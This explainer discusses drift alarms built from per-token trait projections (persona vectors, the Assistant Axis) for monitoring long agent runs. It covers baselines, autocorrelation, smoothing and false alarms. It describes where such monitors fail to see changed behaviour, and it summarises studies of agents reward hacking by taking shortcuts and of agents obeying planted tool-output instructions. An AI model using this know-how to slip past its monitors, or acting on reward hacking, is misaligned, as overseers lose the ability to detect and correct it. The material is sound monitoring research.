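# Drift Alarms from Per-Token Trait Projections in Long Agent Runs

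## What is a trait projection, and what is a drift alarm?

A trait projection is a number that measures how far a language model's internal state, at one point in a text, lies along a direction associated with a character trait such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of correctness). A drift alarm is a rule that tracks these numbers over a long task and signals when the model's character has moved away from its normal state and stayed away. Researchers have used trait projections widely on chat models, but drift alarms are still mostly a proposal.

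Drift alarms are needed because autonomous agents can work for hours on a single task. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gathered 57 real agent sessions, most of them programming work. The session they studied most closely ran to 9,643 steps. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model named Python if it had that session as its context, but said it had no preference if the context was filler text of the same length. Ding and colleagues put such questions to a copy of the session to avoid disturbing the original. A program can instead track a score computed from the model's activations while the agent works, without asking questions or copying the session.

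### Activations, tokens, steps and runs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model passes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The resulting vector is the token's activation at that layer, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives the dimensions of two small open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. The Qwen model therefore produces about 100,000 numbers for every token. A trait projection reduces the 3,584 numbers from one layer to a single number.

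An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes a command, a program executes the command, the output is added to the model's context, and the model writes again. A step is one action together with the text generated for it, and is often hundreds or thousands of tokens long. A run is the whole task from start to finish. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) represents a run as one long sequence: the initial instructions, the first response, the tool's output, the second response, and so on. The paper records activations only at tokens that the model generated. A drift monitor has reason to do the same, because the model didn't write the files or error messages in its context. At 500 tokens a step, a run of 5,000 steps produces 2.5 million token scores.

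### How researchers build a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it step by step. The researcher writes two contrasting system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it. The model answers the same questions under both. For the trait "evil", one question concerns a neighbour's lost wallet, and the answer wanted under the first prompt is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A second model then scores every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fall short on either. For each answer that remains, the researcher averages the activations over all generated tokens at one layer. The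 last operation is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation of answers with the trait) − (mean activation of answers without it)

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the subject of the questions. It leaves the trait, along with anything that happened to accompany it in the sample, such as a blunter style or shorter sentences.

The samples are small. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per persona. *Persona Matters* (2026) also uses 20 questions and five phrasings, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses 40 elicitation prompts per trait. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) show how sample size matters, using directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts built from matched synthetic stories. With eight stories on each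 side, the directions sorted unseen stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) Yet two directions built from separate samples of this size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The similarity rose to 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories a side, and exceeded 0.99 when the full set was split into halves with 500 stories a side each. A direction can therefore pass a classification test even though a second sample would produce quite a different one, and an alarm built on it would depend partly on which examples happened to be sampled.

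The researcher also chooses where to read the activations. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) uses two sycophancy directions, one taken from the last token of the prompt at layer 15 and the other from averages over the response at layer 20. The response average is the closer match for a monitor that scores generated text.

Researchers commonly check a finished direction by steering, which means adding the vector to the activations during generation and seeing whether the trait grows stronger in the output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that it does, for directions extracted very early in a model's training as well as late. Steering shows that pushing along the direction changes behaviour, but an alarm depends on the converse, that a change in behaviour moves the reading, and there is less evidence for this. Scherbakov and colleagues searched large samples of real chats and web pages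 for the texts with the most extreme readings, and a judge model confirmed at least one natural example for every concept and at least 64 for about nine concepts in ten. High readings are therefore often right, but a search among the top-ranked texts doesn't show how often ordinary text produces a high reading by mistake, which determines the false-alarm rate.

### The Assistant Axis

A sycophancy direction is of use only against sycophancy. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, constructed something broader, a direction that measures how close a model is to its default character as a helpful assistant. They worked with three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles that ranges from editor and jester to oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each, which makes 1,200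 answers per role. A judge model marked whether each answer fully adopted the role, partly adopted it or ignored it. The mean activation over the response tokens of the answers that passed gave a vector for the role. For comparison the models answered the same questions as themselves, under four neutral system prompts and once with none. The axis is again a difference of means:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing vectors)

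Lu and colleagues had first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the role vectors. In all three models, the leading component had roles such as analyst, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and trickster at the other. Its cosine similarity with the difference of means was above 0.71 at the middle layer. They recommend using the difference of means when repeating the work on another model, because the leading component there may not correspond to likeness to the Assistant.

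A high score on this axis is healthy, so drift appears as a fall, whereas on a sycophancy direction it appears as a rise. The three models are also quite different from the ones that carry out long agent runs. None is a frontier model, none had reasoning training, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The sessions in *ContextEcho* come from Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents.

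### The projection

Given a direction v and the activation h of one token at the same layer, the trait score is

s = (v · h) / |v|

where v · h is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and |v| is the length of v. Dividing by the length turns v into a unit vector, so that the score depends on where v points and not on how long it is.

This example uses vectors of three numbers instead of 3,584. The vector v = (2, −1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. A token with activation (1.5, 0.6, 0.9) has a dot product with v of 3.0 − 0.6 + 1.8 = 4.2, so its score is 4.2 / 3 = 1.4. If the next two tokens have activations (0.3, 1.2, 0.6) and (2.1, 0, 0.9), their scores are 0.2 and 2.0, and the mean over the three tokens is 1.2. Averaging the three activations first and then projecting the result also gives 1.2, because projection is linear. For the same reason,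 the per-turn averages that Lu and colleagues plot are exactly the means of the token scores in each conversational turn.

Some researchers, including Scherbakov and colleagues, also divide by the length of h, which gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The first token above then scores 0.76 instead of 1.4, and the two averages are no longer equivalent.

Scores depend on the model, the layer and the direction, so a score of 1.4 is high or low only relative to the scores the same model produces when it is working properly. The distribution of those scores is the baseline.

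### From token scores to an alarm

A drift alarm scores every generated token and combines the scores within each step into one step score, for instance their mean. It compares each step score with the baseline and adds the result to a running tally of evidence. The alarm fires when the tally crosses a threshold fixed beforehand.

A drift alarm keeps a running tally because single scores are noisy. In a simple example, healthy step scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from step to step. These conditions are probably more favorable than those in real data. A rule that fires whenever one step falls below 0.4, four standard deviations below the mean, goes off about once in 32,000 healthy steps. In runs as long as the 9,643-step session, that means a false alarm in roughly one healthy run in four. If the mean falls to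 1.0 and stays there, the same rule takes about 740 steps on average to fire. The mean of 25 consecutive steps has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so the same fall puts it five standard deviations below normal.

Drift here means a lasting departure of the agent's character from its baseline. It can be abrupt, as when the mean score falls from 1.2 to 1.0 at step 3,000 and stays there, or slow, as when the mean falls by 0.0001 per step and takes 2,000 steps to drop the same amount. A brief spike is not drift. For example, the score might drop to 0.2 for three steps because the agent is writing a villain's lines for a game, then return to its earlier level. The single-step rule fires on the spike but is slow to respond to both kinds of drift, the opposite of what an alarm should do. A change of subject can also shift the score for a long time while character stays the same, and no rule based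 on the score alone can distinguish that from drift.

A baseline taken from the opening steps of the run being monitored may count drift as normal. In Ding and colleagues' sessions, the shift in manner was often already present at the earliest point they measured. Taking the baseline from separate healthy runs avoids this problem, provided those runs resemble the one being monitored.

A false alarm is an alarm in a run, or a stretch of a run, where character has not changed. There are two common ways to measure how often false alarms happen. The average run length is the mean number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed, which is 32,000 in the example. The per-run false-positive rate is the share of healthy runs with at least one alarm, which is about a quarter in the example.

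Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a real shift and the alarm. A delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) therefore aims for the smallest delay achievable at a fixed false-alarm rate when detecting that a model has begun to invent facts in the middle of an answer. The monitor's design can also add delay. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the monitor averaged over 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not fire before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34.

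Measuring a delay also requires knowing when the shift began. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) asked a language model to mark the step where each deviation started in agent runs with deliberately constructed deviations. On a sample of 21 runs, the model matched the label exactly in 63.2% of cases and came within one step in 84.2%. A one-step error hardly matters when delays last dozens of steps. But a slow change of character has no definite first step, unlike the deviations in this test, which were departures from an authorised role.

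### How much of the chain exists

As of October 2026, no published system appears to run the whole chain, from trait scores to a calibrated alarm, on agent runs. Only parts of the chain exist separately. Lu and colleagues list real-time measurement of the Assistant Axis in deployment as future work.

Scoring is the most advanced part. Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers behind the axis, offers a demonstration with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia that displays the projection while a user chats with a model. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* detects personality shifts from activations in 2,940 simulated conversations with Gemma 2 27B, and suggests monitoring deployed models as an application. *MONICA* (2025) is closer to a live monitor because it tracks sycophancy and intervenes during generation, but it does so within a single chain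 of reasoning. Scherbakov and colleagues scored agents on all 1,036 of their directions at each turn, while the models attempted coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. They standardised the scores and plotted them against the agent's cycle of edits and tests to study what the model represents at each stage.

Existing alarms for long interactions use other signals. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM, a test that accumulates evidence of a change, to agents' observable behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a drift detector for coding agents that compares the user's prompts with short descriptions of good and bad conduct. It uses text because companies that sell access to closed models do not provide activations. For the same reason, only a model's developer or someone who hosts an open-weight model could run an alarm on trait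 projections. Alarm rules also do not always work as well on a different model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* reports that a CUSUM rule on output quality, developed on GPT-4o-mini, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues when applied unchanged to Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, comes closest to using activations to raise alarms in agents. He trained probes (small classifiers that take activations as input) to detect four targets: high-stakes requests, upcoming refusals, obedience to malicious instructions planted in a tool's output, and failure at browser tasks. None of these is a character trait, and his rule uses the single highest score in a case instead of accumulating evidence over steps. He set each threshold on separate data before the test. On the planted instructions, one probe reached an AUROC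 of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed when the threshold was meant to allow 5% false alarms. Other probes in the same setting, with thresholds meant for 10%, gave false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases. Activations improved detection at low false-alarm rates for high-stakes requests and refusals, neither of which involves an agent. None of the four settings produced a valid alarm by Gao's own criteria.

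## How does the score behave over a long run, and what moves it besides character?

No one appears to have published trait scores tracked over a long agent run. In the closest work, Lu and colleagues tracked scores on the Assistant Axis through simulated conversations of at most 15 turns. Even in these short conversations, the score moved a good deal, and the user's requests explained much of the movement.

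### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues tested four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain they wrote five user characters, and a language model proposed 20 topics per character, which makes 100 conversations per domain. Another model played the user. They repeated the experiment with three models in that role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) in case the result depended on the habits of one simulated user, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The model under study had no system prompt.

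For each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over all response tokens and all conversations that reached that turn, then projected the average onto the axis. In coding and writing conversations, the score fell slightly but stayed in the range of the default Assistant. In therapy and philosophy conversations, it ended much lower. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

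The curves look smooth because each point averages up to 100 conversations and every token of each response. An alarm monitors only one run, so its series will be much rougher, but the averaged curves don't show by how much.

### Subject matter and character

To find out what moves the score, Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning. From these they predicted the score of the response to each message, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the score, depending on the model (R² = 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response (R² = 0.10).

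They conclude that the score depends mostly on the latest message and less on the previous score. This is an interpretation of the two figures and not a direct test, because neither regression had the previous score as an input. A rough calculation supports their conclusion. Suppose the score depends only on the current message plus independent noise, and the message accounts for 65% of the variance. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of about 0.55, the current message will predict the change in score with an R² of about 0.10. The 0.55 is a guess, but consecutive messages in one conversation are usually about similar things.

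The score stayed high when users asked for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits or practical instructions. It fell when they demanded that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience is like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or made emotional disclosures. A change of subject can therefore be mistaken for a change of character. If a user asks a coding agent to write a game's dialogue in the voice of a bitter old sailor, the score will probably fall and stay low until the work is done. The monitor would need to correct the score for subject matter.

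Some shifts that follow the subject are harmful, though. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who arranges insider trading. The score dropped as the model began to supply unethical information. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, the score was back in the Assistant range, and the model, which had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, refused the next one, for help with a fake passport, in half of the samples. The requests changed the model's behavior as well as its score, so a correction that removes every score change predictable from the requests would also remove some real drift.

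The regression probably overstates how much subject matter would move the score in a coding run. Its messages came from conversations as different as therapy and debugging, and part of the R² reflects the gap between those domains. Subjects vary less within one programming task. An agent may also work for hundreds of steps after a single user message, and the new text in its context then comes from tools. It is not known whether tool output moves the score the way user messages do.

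Character also accounts for only a minority of the variance in a model's activations. In 18,777 responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats, Lu and colleagues found that the components they had derived by comparing roles explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. A trait score is a dot product with the trait direction, so content and syntax change it only to the extent that they move activations along that direction. The percentages cover variance in all directions, so they don't show how much of the score's variation comes from content and syntax.

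### Code, tool output, reasoning and context length

An agent's output is more varied than a chat model's, with code, shell commands, explanations and often long reasoning. No published work appears to compare trait scores across these kinds of text, so the claims below about the first three sources of variation are inferences.

Code probably has a different average score from prose, since trait directions come from prose answers and can carry some of their style. Suppose code tokens average 1.0 and prose tokens 1.4. A step that is 80% code then averages 1.08, and a step that is 80% prose averages 1.32. Moving from writing a program to documenting it would therefore change the agent's score by 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 drop used earlier as an example of drift.

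Tool output may move the score even if the monitor scores only generated tokens, because those tokens depend on what the model has just read. An agent summarising a furious customer complaint may have an unusual score for that reason alone.

Reasoning tokens could also score differently. Models often hesitate, correct themselves and comment on their own progress while reasoning, and in conversation, asking a model to reflect on its own processes was one of the things that lowered the Assistant score. Lu and colleagues studied models without reasoning training or with reasoning switched off, so their results give no baseline for reasoning tokens. If these tokens do score lower, a harder problem that needs more of them would lower the step's average.

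*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how activations change with context length, though it examined whole activations rather than trait projections. The paper tested two language models on samples from the Pile, a large collection of English text. The activations' intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways in which they vary) grew steadily with position in the text. The activations were also non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties changed with position, including the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Part of that is due to geometry, since any 500 vectors span a sizeable portion of a space with a few thousand dimensions, and the paper plots a baseline for comparison.

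If trait scores also change with position, a model's score at step 4,000 could differ from its score at step 40 with no change of character. A gradual trend of this kind would look just like slow drift. When a coding agent's context fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary. This process, called compaction, makes the context much shorter at once, so a score that depends on context length could jump.

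### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Neighbouring tokens' scores tend to be high or low together, because the model computes each activation partly from those of earlier tokens and because neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same sentence and topic. A step of 5,000 tokens therefore supplies fewer than 5,000 independent readings. The autocorrelation at lag k measures this dependence as the correlation between scores k tokens apart.

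The simplest model of such a series is a first-order process:

s_t = μ + ρ(s_{t−1} − μ) + ε_t

Here s_t is the score of token t, μ is the long-run mean, ρ is the correlation between adjacent scores, and ε_t is noise that is independent across tokens. The correlation at lag k is ρᵏ, so each extra token of distance multiplies it by ρ.

The mean of n independent scores with variance σ² has a variance of σ²/n. When scores are correlated, every pair of them adds to the variance of the mean. For large n the result is

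(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

A smaller number of independent scores would give the same variance. That number is the effective sample size:

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, 5,000 tokens carry as much information about the mean as about 263 independent tokens (5,000 × 0.1/1.9). The table shows the effect of ρ when a single token score has a standard deviation of 1.

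| ρ | Correlation 10 tokens apart | Effective sample size of 5,000 tokens | Standard deviation of their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,667 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 263 | 0.062 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 25 | 0.20 |

The same arithmetic applies to step scores. In the earlier example, independent steps with a standard deviation of 0.2 gave a 25-step mean with a standard deviation of 0.04. If adjacent steps have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.07, and a fall of 0.2 is three standard deviations instead of five. A test that assumes independence will give more false alarms than its formula predicts.

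The value of ρ for trait scores is unknown. The nearest measurement is in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks each activation into a few active features out of thousands, each with its own direction. Luo and colleagues projected activations onto these directions, the same calculation as a trait projection. After a feature became active, its projection stayed above its average on later tokens, for a length of time that varied widely between features. The projection returned to normal sooner when they joined sentences from unrelated documents, so part of the persistence came from the document as a whole.

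Luo and colleagues also trained an autoencoder that learns how long each feature should persist. Most features were short-lived, but a small group lasted much longer. A classifier that used only the slowest features identified a text's subject nearly as well as one that used features the researchers chose using subject labels. A trait direction that overlaps with such features would have high autocorrelation and respond strongly to subject matter. That is an inference from results on ordinary text and two small models, the larger with about two billion parameters.

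The first-order formula is probably too optimistic as well. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the autocorrelation of whole activations in five open models with up to nine billion parameters. The correlation faded slowly with distance, and more slowly in deeper layers. It levelled off above zero because each text has its own average activation. Shuffling the tokens within each text, which destroys their order but keeps the average, left only this constant part.

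A first-order process has no such constant part. If trait scores have one, estimating ρ from adjacent tokens will give too large an effective sample size. If any two scores from the same run have a correlation of at least 0.1, however far apart they are, the effective sample size can't exceed 10, even with millions of tokens. More tokens from the same run then do little to improve a baseline, so the operator needs more runs.

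### Changes of manner in long coding sessions

Lu's experiments suggest that coding keeps a model close to its default character. Ding and colleagues found changes in much longer coding sessions, but their benchmark, ContextEcho, grades what models write and, apart from one side experiment, doesn't measure activations. It is therefore evidence that a model's manner changes in long sessions, but not that a trait score would change too.

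The 57 sessions came from the everyday work of 29 people. Ding and colleagues cut each transcript at several points and, at each cut, asked a model questions about itself. The main results use five of the 25 questions, all related to programming, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. The control was again meaningless filler of the same length, divided into the same turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without being shown which context came before it. The drift gap is the average grade after filler minus the average grade after the real session.

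Of the 23 models from 10 organisations tested on the 9,643-step session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points in the session, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more assistant-like, to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Kimi K2.6, tested at only one point, had a gap of +1.00. Neither the developer nor reasoning training predicted the result. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer as Claude Haiku 4.5, had a gap of −0.05, within noise of zero. Newer models differ just as much. On a ten-session subset in September 2026, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6 Astra. An operator can't assume that a shift found in one model will occur in its successor.

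All 23 models read a transcript that a Claude model had produced, so for most of them the test measures how they respond to another model's work, not whether they would drift over a session of their own. A shuffled or unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the real one did, which suggests that the cause is agent transcripts in general rather than this particular history.

The gap appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from almost none at step 5 to 0.68 by step 25. Over the full set of sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model under test, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. If trait scores follow the same course, an alarm that looks for a change partway through a run will often miss the shift because it has already happened.

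Compaction barely changed the gap. Across the 169 compactions in the sessions, the average change was −0.03, within the ±0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as equivalent to no change. An operator therefore can't count on compaction to restore the original manner.

The measured size of the shift depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 on the three-point scale over all sessions, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. The judges agreed better on which models drift more. Ding and colleagues also found a shift with a test that needs no judge. They asked four older Claude models for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting, and the models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler.

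A short reminder reversed most of the change. Ding and colleagues call it the anchor, and it consists of two user messages with scripted replies, about 78 tokens long. In the first message, the user tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. The second demonstrates a one-line answer to a request for a command. The anchor raised Claude Sonnet 5's average grade from 1.54 to 2.91. Stating the same instructions twice without the demonstration gave 2.99, and exchanges of the same shape about unrelated matters gave 1.90 to 2.16, so some of the gain comes from any brief, orderly exchange. Much of the rest may come from the model simply following instructions, since the reminder tells it to disclaim the preferences that lowered its grade.

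Lu and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both studied Qwen 3 32B. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, its Assistant score stayed in the normal range during coding. In all 57 of Ding and colleagues' sessions, which used a different judge, its answers shifted, by 0.47 on average. The two results are compatible because the first concerns activations while the model helps with code, over at most 15 turns, and the second concerns answers to personal questions after a much longer session. A model might keep a normal score while it writes code and still answer differently when someone asks about its tastes. A monitor that scores only the agent's ordinary work could miss that change.

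In the side experiment, which also used Qwen, Ding and colleagues measured the gap on the Assistant Axis between the model with recent session content in its context and the model with no context. They then added a vector along the axis to close the gap. This necessarily moved the score back towards the Assistant range, but the answers didn't become more assistant-like, so under those settings a normal score didn't mean normal behaviour. The original gap also can't count as a measurement of drift, because any context differs from an empty one in length and subject matter as well as in its effect on character.

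## How are thousands of token scores reduced to one usable series?

A drift alarm needs one number per step, on a scale that is comparable between step 40 and step 4,000. To produce it, the monitor selects which tokens to include, averages their scores within each step, subtracts the average expected for that kind of step, divides by the usual spread, and smooths the results across steps. Most of the evidence for these operations comes from probes for targets other than traits, such as misuse, reward hacking or invented facts.

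### Selecting the tokens

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "detection mask" for the set of tokens a monitor scores. In a drift monitor, the mask should cover only text the model generated. The operator must still decide how to handle reasoning, code and the fixed formatting of tool calls. Formatting tokens barely change between steps, so they probably carry little information about character, yet they can make up most of a short step. Reasoning may have a different normal score from visible output, which is a reason to give it its own series.

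The mask should also match the way the researcher built the direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared three ways of turning a text into one score: the last token alone, the mean over all tokens, and the highest-scoring token. With directions fitted at the last token, the highest-scoring token did worse than the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The mean did better than the last token for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but these differences were not statistically significant. The highest-scoring token never did better than the last token, even with directions computed from averaged activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues' recipe builds trait directions from such averages, so the matching score is a mean over generated tokens.

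*PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 ways to combine token activations, includes finer selection rules that keep only names, only the last piece of each word, or only the subjects, verbs and objects of sentences. Such rules suit prose better than shell commands.

### Averaging within a step

If step t has n tokens in the mask, with scores s₁ to sₙ, the step score is their mean:

x_t = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

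Steps differ greatly in length, and the mean score of a short step is much noisier than that of a long one. If a single token score has a standard deviation of 1 and adjacent scores have a correlation of 0.9, the mean of 20 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.74, and the mean of 2,000 tokens about 0.10. If a monitor treats all step scores alike, most of the extreme values will come from short steps. The monitor can instead merge short steps until they reach a minimum number of tokens, or use an expected spread for each step that depends on its length.

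The plain mean also depends on the mix of code and prose. In the earlier example, code tokens average 1.0 and prose tokens 1.4, so a step's score moves between those values as the proportions change. Averaging the code and the prose separately, then taking the mean of the two, gives 1.2 whatever the mix, but the score is noisier when one kind is scarce. If a 500-token step has only ten tokens of prose, those ten determine half of its score.

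### Subtracting a baseline and dividing by the spread

The next two operations put all steps on a common scale:

z_t = (x_t − m_k) / s_k

Here k is the kind of step, m_k is the mean score of healthy steps of that kind, and s_k is their standard deviation. Suppose healthy coding steps have a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and healthy documentation steps have a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A score of 1.08 then gives z = 0 in a coding step and z = −1.6 in a documentation step. A single baseline for both kinds would give the two steps the same z.

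The kinds should come from facts the agent's software already records, such as the tool called or the type of file edited. Very narrow kinds leave too few healthy steps to estimate m_k and s_k. Drift can also change which kinds of steps the agent takes. If an agent that used to fix bugs without comment begins to write long explanations, the monitor will compare those explanations with healthy documentation and may score them as normal. Counting how often each kind of step occurs would reveal this change, which the corrected score hides.

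Scores may also need a baseline for position in the run. For example, a monitor can compare the score at step 4,000 with scores from healthy steps that had about as much text in their context. This applies the idea behind the filler control that Ding and colleagues used.

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tests how much context adds to an activation score for reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing the intended task. Wilhelm and Kao fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models on harmless data, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They then ran the models as agents in a text-based household game with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task was complete.

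A classifier trained to distinguish the activations of the harmless and reward-hacking models scored each reasoning token from 0 to 1. Wilhelm and Kao reduced each step's scores to five numbers: the mean, the last token's score, the mean over the last fifth of the tokens, the difference between late and early tokens, and the slope over the last fifth. They summarised entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, in the same way. A logistic regression then predicted whether the agent's next action would be bad, using both sets of numbers and context such as the position in the run, the reasoning budget, the previous action and the available shortcuts.

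They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores the same as the share of positive cases, so they reported the gain over that share. In 7,322 steps from the Qwen agents, 53% of the next actions were bad in the broad sense, which includes invalid or counterproductive moves. The gain was 0.020 with activation summaries alone, 0.102 with entropy alone, and 0.164 with all inputs including context. Explicit shortcut use was much rarer, with 184 cases. For this behaviour, which the score was built to detect, the gain was 0.109 with activations alone, 0.131 with activations and entropy, and 0.111 with all inputs including context. Predictions were therefore better with context for bad actions in general, but not for explicit shortcut use.

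Adding context to a logistic regression is similar to subtracting a baseline, because the regression sums its weighted inputs and the context term shifts the score by an amount that depends on the context. That amount is fitted to predict labelled bad actions, whereas m_k is the average score of healthy steps and, like s_k, needs only healthy runs. Context can also predict a bad action on its own, for instance because a shortcut is available, so the gain of 0.164 doesn't measure how well context corrected the score.

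Average scores need some correction because they differ widely between models, even for harmless agents. The harmless Qwen agent had a mean score of 0.495, compared with 0.005 for Llama and 0.075 for Falcon. Among the Qwen agents, the one trained only on reward hacking had the highest mean, 0.966, but took shortcuts in 1.9% of steps. An agent trained on a mixture had a lower mean, 0.894, and took shortcuts in 45% of steps. An agent trained on another mixture averaged 0.283, below the harmless agent, but took shortcuts in 4.9% of steps, compared with the harmless agent's 0.3%. Even with a correct baseline, the size of a deviation may be a poor measure of how much the agent's behaviour has changed.

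### Smoothing across steps

The standardised scores z₁, z₂, … are still noisy. Four common ways to combine them are:

Plain mean of the first t steps: A_t = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_t) / t

Rolling mean of the last w steps: R_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−w+1}) / w

Maximum of rolling means: the largest R_t so far

Exponentially weighted average (EMA): E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}

The plain mean responds more and more slowly as a run goes on. If scores shift by one standard deviation at step 3,000, the plain mean has moved by only 0.03 standard deviations a hundred steps later. A rolling mean with w = 25 reflects the full shift after 25 steps. The maximum of rolling means summarizes a whole text or run as one number, which exceeds a threshold exactly when the rolling mean has exceeded it at some step.

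The EMA gives the newest score a weight of λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. It needs only one stored number, whereas a rolling mean needs the last w scores. If the scores are independent with variance σ², each contributes its squared weight times σ² to the variance of the EMA, which settles at

σ²λ² × (1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + …) = σ² × λ/(2 − λ)

With λ = 0.5 the variance is a third of the original, so the standard deviation is 0.58 of the original. With λ = 0.05 it is 0.16. The smoother series responds more slowly:

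| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to a single step | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Rolling mean with the same standard deviation | 3 steps | 39 steps |
| Steps to register half of a sudden shift | 1 | 14 |
| Steps to register 90% of it | 4 | 45 |
| Lag behind a steady slope | 1 step | 19 steps |

The lag matters less than it appears from the table, because a monitor can detect a shift before the average fully reflects it. After a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the fast average eventually moves by 1.7 of its own standard deviations. The slow average passes 1.7 of its own standard deviations after seven steps and eventually reaches 6.2.

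Correlation between steps weakens the smoothing. If adjacent steps have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, the slow EMA's standard deviation is 0.27 of the original instead of 0.16, and the fast EMA's is 0.75 instead of 0.58. Differences between healthy runs are a more serious limit, because smoothing within a run can't remove them. Suppose step scores vary around their run's average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the averages of healthy runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. An EMA with λ = 0.05 reduces the within-run standard deviation to 0.03, but the total standard deviation across runs stays slightly above 0.1.

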